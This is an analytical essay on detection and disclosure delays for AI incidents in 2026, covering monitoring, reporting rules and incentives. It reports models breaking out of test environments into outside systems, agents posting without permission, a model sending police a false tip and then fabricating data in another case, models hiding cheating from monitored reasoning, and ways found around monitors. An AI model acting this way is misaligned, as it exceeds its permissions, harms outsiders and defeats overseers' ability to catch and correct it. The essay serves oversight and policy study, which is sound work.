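| Incident | Began | Detected | Time to detection | Disclosed | Detection to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August 2026 | About 7 months | By 9 September | Under 6 weeks |
| Three break-ins by other Claude models | April 2026 (earliest) | 23–24 July | 12 to 16 weeks | 27 July | 3 to 4 days |
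| OpenAI agents' activity before and during the Hugging Face break-in | 12 May | 19 July | 68 days | By 21 July | 2 days |
| OpenAI agents' posts on a wiki | 24 May | Probably by 21 June | Up to 28 days | 4 September | About 75 days |
| False police tip from Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 July | Between mid-September and 7 October | 2 to 2.7 months | 7 October | Under 3 weeks |
| Anthropic's biological-weapons filter off | May 2025 | April 2026 | About 11 months | 14 August | About 4 months |
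| Models' actions in tests at Britain's AI Security Institute | 25 July or later | 28 July | Up to 3 days | 4 August | 7 days |

In the five cases where a model did something at Anthropic or OpenAI, the median time to detection was between ten and twelve weeks. For the abilities in the dated record, the median was about a month. Five cases are too few for a firm comparison, but the difference is plausible because thousands of curious people try a newly released model, whereas in most of the five cases the only good record was in a company's own files.

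**Anthropic's break-ins.** On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic started the review on 23 July, found suspicious transcripts that day, and had identified all three break-ins by 24 July. The earliest dated from April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

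The search that found these break-ins took two days and came about three months after the first one. Existing methods were enough to find them, but nobody had a reason to look earlier.

The quick search missed a batch of transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while gathering records for METR. The batch included a fourth break-in, from January. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that this run ended only when the model had used up its computing budget. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed these and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. At 50 transcripts a week, people would have needed about 3,500 years to read the 9.2 million.

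The Hugging Face incident shows why the date when someone first sees a sign of trouble needs to be kept separate from the date when someone understands it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents began leaving each other unauthorised messages on 12 May, and one OpenAI team saw some of this activity in late May. The people who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know what it meant. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July. An alert at OpenAI on 19 July set off an investigation, and the next day staff connected the alert to the break-in. More than seven weeks of the delay therefore came after someone at OpenAI had already seen a sign of trouble.

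The law firm Lowenstein Sandler argues that in both companies' cases, the party that caused the harm held the main record and reviewed it only after something outside the company prompted it to. The firm adds that logs no one queries are useful only for reconstructing the past. Its description of events fits Anthropic well but OpenAI less well, since OpenAI later credited one of its own security alerts, though that alert came three days after Hugging Face's announcement.

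An outsider was the first to notice OpenAI's agents posting on a German software wiki. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how the agents wrote about 17,000 posts on the site, which had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. The first post appeared on 24 May, and a moderator spotted the posts in June and began deleting them. On 21 June, someone using OpenAI's network browsed the site the way a person would, and the editing stopped the next day. OpenAI staff probably knew by then. Outside researchers made the posts public on 4 September, and OpenAI acknowledged them a day later. If staff did know in June, most of the wait before the public heard was a delay in disclosure.

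On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* that Anthropic took more than two months to find out. The police learned of it on 7 October, when the company told them. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. As a result, no detective saw the tip or had a chance to question who had sent it.

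The longest delay involved a safeguard rather than a model's behavior. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a wrong setting switched off Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers for about 50,000 contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. The same setting stopped the system from recording what the classifiers would have flagged, so for eleven months the absence of warnings looked like a sign that nothing was wrong.

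Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 go through everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams and 378 from deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the deliberate tests, and found no clear misuse. Anthropic concluded that there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us."

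Britain's AI Security Institute was much quicker to notice a problem. OpenAI says that the institute's security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on 28 July, no more than three days after the tests began, and that staff contained the activity within about an hour. Nobody had to interpret a transcript, because the transfers were suspicious whatever the model had written about them. This kind of monitoring would not detect an ability such as identifying authors from their prose.

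These delays could be shorter than those for a new ability that appears only in a company's records, because a break-in has known signs, such as a real internet address in the transcript, whereas nobody can search for the signs of an ability they haven't thought of. They could also be longer, because the break-ins were so rare. The first three that Anthropic found occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, and a useful ability might show up far more often.

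### More monitoring and less internet

Both companies now monitor much more. Before July, Anthropic watched some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most tests, software checked a sample of transcripts afterwards, so a problem could go unnoticed for months, as NASA's ozone readings did. By the end of August, Anthropic had added a classifier that blocks a model's attempt to leave a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It had also extended its transcript checks to most other internal work by agents.

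OpenAI had been monitoring models' written reasoning in many training runs and in most internal coding work, but not in the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. It now requires this monitoring for all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That rule shortens the time between an alert and a response, but it doesn't help catch events that never set off an alert.

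The changes interrupted work at both companies. Anthropic paused its security tests and, for several weeks, its riskier training. OpenAI also paused some training, and in late August its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold.

Some of the precautions may also make abilities harder to discover. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described more cases of models working around restrictions on websites. The company then cut live web access for its internal evaluations in October, Southern reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). This was sensible, since models were submitting real forms. But a model without internet access can't display an ability that depends on it, such as tracing a rare book through dozens of library catalogues, so users might be the first to see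 it.

It is uncertain how much the new monitors would have helped. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face, over a week earlier than the real alert. Anthropic found that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in its own incidents. But both companies ran these checks after studying the incidents, and during its investigation OpenAI used what it had learned to make its monitors better at finding that kind of behaviour. The results may therefore overstate how well the monitors would catch behaviour the companies haven't seen before.

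### When the written reasoning stops helping

Many of the new monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. Reading this is often the easiest way to see what a model is doing. It could also help people notice unplanned abilities, because the reasoning may show whether the model worked out an answer or recalled it.

Training can make this reasoning less informative. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI describe penalising a model when its reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on a task. The model learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating. Anyone who read only its reasoning would have thought the problem was mostly solved. The researchers advised developers against putting strong training pressure on the chain of thought. In October 2026, Google also reported that penalising written reasoning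 had hidden a model's shortcuts.

Companies can also put pressure on the reasoning by accident. Anthropic found that several faults in its training software had caused a fraction of its runs to train on the chain of thought. It froze changes to its training tasks for about a month from April 2026 while it rebuilt the system. The reasoning can also become less revealing in newer models. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI found a substantial decline in how much its Astra model's chain of thought could reveal about misbehaviour.

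A model that leaves its shortcuts out of its written reasoning may leave out other things. If it solved a problem by an unexpected method but wrote down only a conventional explanation, a reader would have less reason to suspect a new ability. Actions and results are harder to disguise, so a company looking for unplanned abilities should also check those, even though they take longer to interpret.

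### How to tell whether the delay has become shorter

A run of quick detections in late 2026 would not by itself show that monitoring works. By early December, nobody could have found a September incident after a delay of more than about three months, so the slow cases from that autumn were still missing. A fair comparison would use the same detection window for both periods. For example, a company could work out what share of the incidents from the first half of 2026 it detected within 90 days, then do the same for the first half of 2027. It would also have to repeat the big search of its archives later to find incidents its monitors had missed. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September with six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour, could supply some of the dates if each report said when the behaviour first occurred, when it first triggered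 an alert and when someone understood it.

Companies could get an answer sooner by planting transcripts. An outside group would write 200 realistic ones and add them to the company's records on random days, without telling the people who run the monitors. Half would contain problems that the monitors already look for, such as an attempt to reach the internet. The other half would show abilities that nobody had listed, such as breaking a cipher or naming the author of an anonymous letter. The group would record how many days passed before a person at the company understood each one. In a related test, a METR staff member spent three weeks in February and March 2026 looking for ways around Anthropic's monitoring and found several new weaknesses.

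If the company found most of the first hundred within a day and almost none of the second hundred within three months, its monitoring would have shortened the time it takes to notice familiar problems but barely changed it for unplanned abilities. This currently seems the most likely result, because nearly all the monitoring the companies added in 2026 is designed to detect behaviour they had already seen.

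## Who gains from looking, and who gains from telling

Companies find it harder to justify searching for abilities nobody has thought of than monitoring for known problems, because the search costs money and may turn up something they would rather not deal with. How long an ability goes unnoticed therefore depends partly on who would benefit from noticing it.

### Three decisions

Someone first has to decide to look, for example by running an odd test or reading a stored transcript. They then decide whether to believe the result or put it down to luck, and finally whether to tell the people who need to know. The delay in noticing ends with the second decision, and the delay before disclosure comes from the third. Each table entry lists a possible gain, then a possible loss.

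| Group | Looking | Believing | Telling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | A new product; staff time, or a reason to postpone a release | An early start on sales or safeguards; the cost of the safeguards | Public trust; help for rivals and attention from regulators |
| Businesses that deploy models | Cheaper ways to work; time away from customers | A better service; new risks to check | A fix for a problem; the loss of a useful trick to competitors |
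| Testers | Something to report; little time for anything off the list | A reputation for sharp work; embarrassment if it was a fluke | A public warning; perhaps less access next time |
| Staff | Interesting work; a missed deadline | Credit for the discovery; an argument with the product team | A safer product; perhaps their job |
| Users | Fun or profit; a wasted evening | A trick that works every time; hours of repeat trials | Attention online; a trick that the developer may block |

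Businesses that deploy models may be the least likely to report new capabilities. For example, a translation agency might find that a model can identify which clauses of a contract someone has copied from another language. The agency could charge for this. If it told the developer, the developer might soon advertise the ability to every other agency.

### Abilities that sell and abilities that cost

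Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model has a certain unplanned ability, and a proper search would cost $2 million. If the ability would bring in $200 million, the search is worth $20 million on average, so the developer should look.

Now suppose the ability is dangerous, and finding it would mean spending $200 million on safeguards and a late release. Let f be the chance that an ability the company missed later causes a scandal, and H the cost of that scandal in lawsuits and lost customers. In millions of dollars, looking pays only if 0.1 × (fH − 200) is more than 2, which means fH must be more than 220. If H is $1 billion, f has to be above 22%. A company that thinks the true chance is 10% would save money by not looking, although the public might be much worse off. (The figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that finding the ability prevents the scandal.)

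People who expect companies to look anyway can point out that reputation, liability and competition all raise f or H. A rival that trains a similar model on similar text may find the same ability and announce it first. Users may find it too, so f should be higher for a popular public model than for one that only staff can use.

A company can also gain from announcing that its model has dangerous abilities. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes both companies trying to persuade investors that they are growing fast and governments that their models are safe. OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of skill at computer security, and that only trusted testers would get the strongest of those skills at first. This limits sales for a while, but it also shows investors that the model is powerful. Anthropic likewise announced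 Mythos Preview's hacking skills after only a month of testing, and neither case suggests that the company was avoiding bad news.

The abilities developers are most likely to neglect are probably awkward ones that few customers would pay for. One example is naming the author of an anonymous text, which creates privacy problems and has a small market. Outsiders recognised this ability both times it appears in the dated record. That fits the theory, but the developers' staff may simply never have thought of trying it.

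Candour can also improve a company's reputation. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praises Anthropic's August 2026 report for revealing alarming things it did not have to disclose, and he thinks slightly better of the company as a result, provided it is not leaving out the worst. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) even lists as a limitation that its models "might have stronger covert capabilities than we believe", meaning abilities to act without getting caught.

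Preparing for outside reviewers can also lead a company to check its own records. Anthropic, for example, came across its fourth break-in while gathering transcripts for METR.

### The cryptography announcement

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models in the preceding months. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed, but the companies said they were not an immediate threat to the public.

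The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name any algorithm, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They advised everyone to move to post-quantum cryptography. These newer standards, designed to resist quantum computers, use different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses.

Both companies had decided to look for cryptographic skills, which they test before releasing a model. The skill was not a complete surprise, because in July Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described two attacks that researchers found using Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, and the other worked on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use, and Anthropic described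 both in detail. It had become secretive by December because the new weaknesses were in cryptography that people rely on.

Without the discovery dates, outsiders can't calculate the noticing delay or the time to disclosure. Disclosure is also incomplete. The government knows what the weaknesses are, but the people who run most of the affected systems know only that they should switch to the new standards quickly.

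There is a good case for this secrecy. Publishing the methods now would help attackers immediately, while replacing cryptography takes a long time. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which know exactly what is wrong, don't expect to finish before the first half of 2027. System owners can also protect themselves without knowing the methods, because the replacement already exists, whereas people normally can't repair a software flaw until someone tells them where it is.

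One argument against secrecy is that two companies made the discovery separately within months of each other, so others may soon do the same. The joint statement also includes a warning that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. Each month of secrecy is therefore worth less than it seems, because a hostile group may already have the methods while most system owners are still planning.

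Vague warnings also cause confusion. On 2 December, three US agencies said they saw no immediate and widespread threat, while a separate notice from the National Security Agency described "a significant threat". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets. Bitcoin rose by about 3% on the day of the agencies' joint statement and then fell back, although Anthropic and OpenAI had not said whether the mathematics behind Bitcoin was affected.

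The Rupture Brief also objects that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming the private property of two companies and some officials. The concern is fair because the NSA both breaks and protects codes, so it could gain from slow disclosure. There is no public evidence that the NSA has delayed anything for that reason, and it has urged people to switch quickly.

Secrecy also makes the claims hard to check. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), about the July attacks, the cryptographer Matthew Green explains that a full attack is very easy to verify because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys. An attack that only makes code-breaking somewhat faster is much harder to verify. A machine-checked proof helps, but experts still have to confirm that it proves the right statement.

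If the December weaknesses allow a full attack, the companies could demonstrate it without publishing the method. A small committee could generate new keys, hand over only the public halves, and see whether the companies recover the private halves. The committee would learn which algorithm was affected but not how to break it. If a weakness only reduces the work an attack would take, some outside cryptographers would have to see the method.

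Withholding the methods for now seems right, but withholding the discovery dates is harder to justify. The dates might give rivals some idea of how fast the models are improving, but they would not help anyone break a code. The companies could at least publish the dates after the migration. Green argued in July, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), that there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking cryptography, because the world was already changing its standards. That argument depends on the results eventually becoming public.

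### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Public-key cryptography was first developed in secret. It lets strangers exchange private messages, because anyone can know the key that locks a message but only the recipient has the key that opens it. James Ellis, who worked for the British intelligence agency GCHQ, set out the idea in January 1970. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in November 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another a few months later. GCHQ made none of this public until December 1997.

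GCHQ kept its secret for 24 years, but other people had the ability within four. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a method equivalent to Williamson's in November 1976, and in 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman announced RSA, which is nearly the same as Cocks's method. As with the pulsars seen at a military radar station, for most of those 24 years the secrecy denied the discoverers credit but did little harm to anyone else.

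But GCHQ was hiding a useful tool, while Anthropic and OpenAI are hiding a way to break tools that people already use. A closer match is differential cryptanalysis, a powerful method of attacking ciphers. IBM's researchers knew of it by 1974, while designing a cipher that became a US standard. They strengthened the cipher against the method and, after discussions with the NSA, kept the method secret. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it around 1990, and IBM's Don Coppersmith confirmed the earlier discovery in 1994.

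One secret lasted less than four years before someone else published the idea, and the other lasted about sixteen. Few people outside government studied cryptography at the time. Several companies now have models that can search for weaknesses continuously, so the December secrets will probably not last nearly as long.

### What METR could see and what it could print

Anthropic has let METR read documents that the public cannot. Their dealings in 2025 and 2026 show how a company can gain from giving outsiders access while still controlling what those outsiders disclose.

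In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed for METR whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing the wrong goals. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted their review but did neither. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but mainly because the models were not capable enough. Examples missing from the public report led METR to believe Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

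Anthropic had meanwhile announced better terms. On 15 October it began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk team, along with company hardware and office space. According to the Japanese article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic has no veto over whether they publish a risk analysis.

In the largest of its autumn studies, METR estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. It concluded that the models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised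 if the true figure were close to 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that about 80% of the speed-up came from AI.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." METR had the right to say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

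Earlier redactions had mattered less. In 2025, METR reviewed a pilot report and found Anthropic's redactions justified on balance. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies removed nothing important to the conclusions except items the report pointed out. The redactions may have grown because the subject changed. Details of how AI speeds up research are valuable to rivals, and outsiders need them to judge the danger, so almost any honest redaction policy would hide some of the best evidence.

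The public version of Anthropic's August report described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, found that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was accurate, but it was more reassuring than the private version because it left out how close the estimate was to two.

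This matters because METR thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, as thinking that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions, but accepts them if the alternative was no study.

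A company can also go wrong in deciding whether to believe the evidence it has. In a review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) found that the company's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer to one question as a "no". METR also criticised the report's argument for overlooking that AI might speed up research substantially before fully automating it. The miscount was small and probably honest, but it made the models look less capable, and a company has less reason to recheck a result that lets it carry on as planned.

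METR needs companies' permission to do this work, so it might soften a finding to keep its access. But the criticism it has published suggests that it hasn't softened its findings much.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

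OpenAI says an investigation found that the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). A spokesperson described a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). An internal memo praised the researchers' work and denied retaliation. OpenAI has not named the policies or the information.

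Researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni give a different account in their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They deny leaking a story about harder-to-monitor models to the press, and say they never knowingly dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They also argue that the investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was still writing its rules as the work went on. Balesni, who was working on commitments between companies, says senior people supported that work and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

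Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, adds the reasons the researchers say they were given. Korbak says the company told him verbally that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, she had asked it to remove the access, and when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it within minutes.

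No outside review has tested either account, and the public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI may have good reasons for not discussing former employees in detail, and a company that investigates security incidents needs to control sensitive information. But the dispute may affect other staff the same way whoever is right. An employee who wants to ask METR about a strange result now knows that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute over information. Without knowing exactly what the company allows, that employee is safest asking nobody.

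The letter asks OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. According to Bot Mutiny, the company's memo agreed with the researchers' recommendations. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives later asked OpenAI to protect whistleblowers.

### When the reporting clocks start

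Laws and company policies can change these incentives by requiring disclosure within a fixed time. Current rules mostly cover incidents, so the time limit starts when a developer learns that something has gone wrong.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline | Does it cover a new ability with no incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Discovering a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Not as an incident, though a risk summary may include it |
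| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Learning of or determining a critical safety incident | 72 hours | Not as an incident |
| EU code of practice | Becoming aware of a model's involvement in a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Sometimes, through an updated safety report |
| OpenAI's framework | An employee flagging a case of misalignment | Depends on the investigation needed | Only if the model also misbehaved |

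California's SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve actual harm, such as death or injury after someone steals a model's weights or a developer loses control of a model. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. The ability to break ciphers fits none of these categories. Large developers must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. Officials could learn of a dangerous new ability that way.

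SB 53 also protects employees who work on such risks if they report a serious danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It does not cover reports to an outside evaluator such as METR, so it would give limited help to someone in the position Korbak describes.

Under the bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025, the 72-hour reporting period started when a developer learned of an incident, or of facts that supported a reasonable belief that one had occurred. In announcing the amended law, Governor Kathy Hochul described the period as starting when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. The difference could matter a great deal, because in the Hugging Face case, OpenAI staff took more than seven weeks to understand the first signs they saw.

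Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The code also comes closest to covering newly discovered abilities. Signatories must update a model's safety report if they have good reason to think their argument for accepting its risks no longer holds. A newly found skill at designing pathogens would surely require an update, but skill at dating old letters would not. The update is due within a "reasonable" time, so a company could take weeks to study the ability first.

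In September 2026, OpenAI introduced a process for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what its developers or users intended. The Chinese news site The Paper (澎湃新闻) describes the process in *OpenAI调整安全问题披露机制* (2026). Any employee can flag a case and ask the company to consider publishing it, even if the case caused no harm and isn't part of a pattern. OpenAI can publish before it fully understands the behaviour. Staff sort the flagged cases by whether they are ready to disclose, need a small investigation or need a large one. Cases that involve other organisations may take longer, and OpenAI can delay publication for security reasons.

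This covers problems at a much earlier stage than the state laws do, but it is voluntary and concerns what models tend to do rather than what they can do. In one of the first six cases, a model used an exposed access key without permission and then made up the data it couldn't get. There would have been nothing to flag if a model had found a brilliant new way to analyse the data while following every instruction.

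In the invented cipher case, the two state laws and OpenAI's framework would not have set any deadline, and the EU code would probably not have required an update for a sixteenth-century cipher. The firm with the vulnerable files would have depended on the company's goodwill. The real cryptographic weaknesses are far more serious, but finding them did not count as an incident under the state laws either.

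A reporting deadline that starts at discovery can discourage companies from looking, because a company can't be late in reporting something it never found. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by also requiring searches, or by penalising companies that ignore obvious signs. A duty to report every surprising ability would go too far, since officials would receive thousands of reports about harmless skills such as chess and poetry. A better rule might cover only new abilities that would change a company's published safety argument, with a deadline for a short first notice and more time for the full analysis.

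### How to tell whether incentives matter

An auditor could use a developer's internal records to check whether unwelcome abilities take longer to come to light than profitable ones. The auditor would list the unplanned abilities the company found over two years and have people who didn't know the dates sort them into those likely to raise sales and those likely to require safeguards. The auditor would then compare when staff first saw each ability, how many trials they ran before accepting it, and when they told anyone outside the company. If staff accepted profitable abilities after 5 trials but those requiring safeguards only after 50, incentives would be affecting what the company believes. If the number of trials was similar but the company announced the abilities requiring safeguards months later, incentives would mainly be affecting when it tells outsiders.

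The comparison should allow for good reasons to delay publication. A company should take longer to publish a way of breaking ciphers than a skill at chess, so the fairer measure is how soon the company told the people who could fix the problem.

New York's law offers another test from 1 January 2027. If it works, the time between an incident and the company's report should fall. If companies respond by taking longer to decide that an incident has occurred, they will report sooner after that decision, but the total time will stay the same. To distinguish these outcomes, researchers would need the date when a person or monitor first detected the problem, as well as the date when the company formally recognised it.

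To check whether the dismissals have discouraged staff from flagging cases, OpenAI could count how many they flagged in the weeks before and after 1 October. It would have to compare these counts with automatic alerts over the same periods, because fewer flags might mean fewer problems. If alerts held steady while staff flags fell by half, the researchers' warning about a chilling effect would look right.
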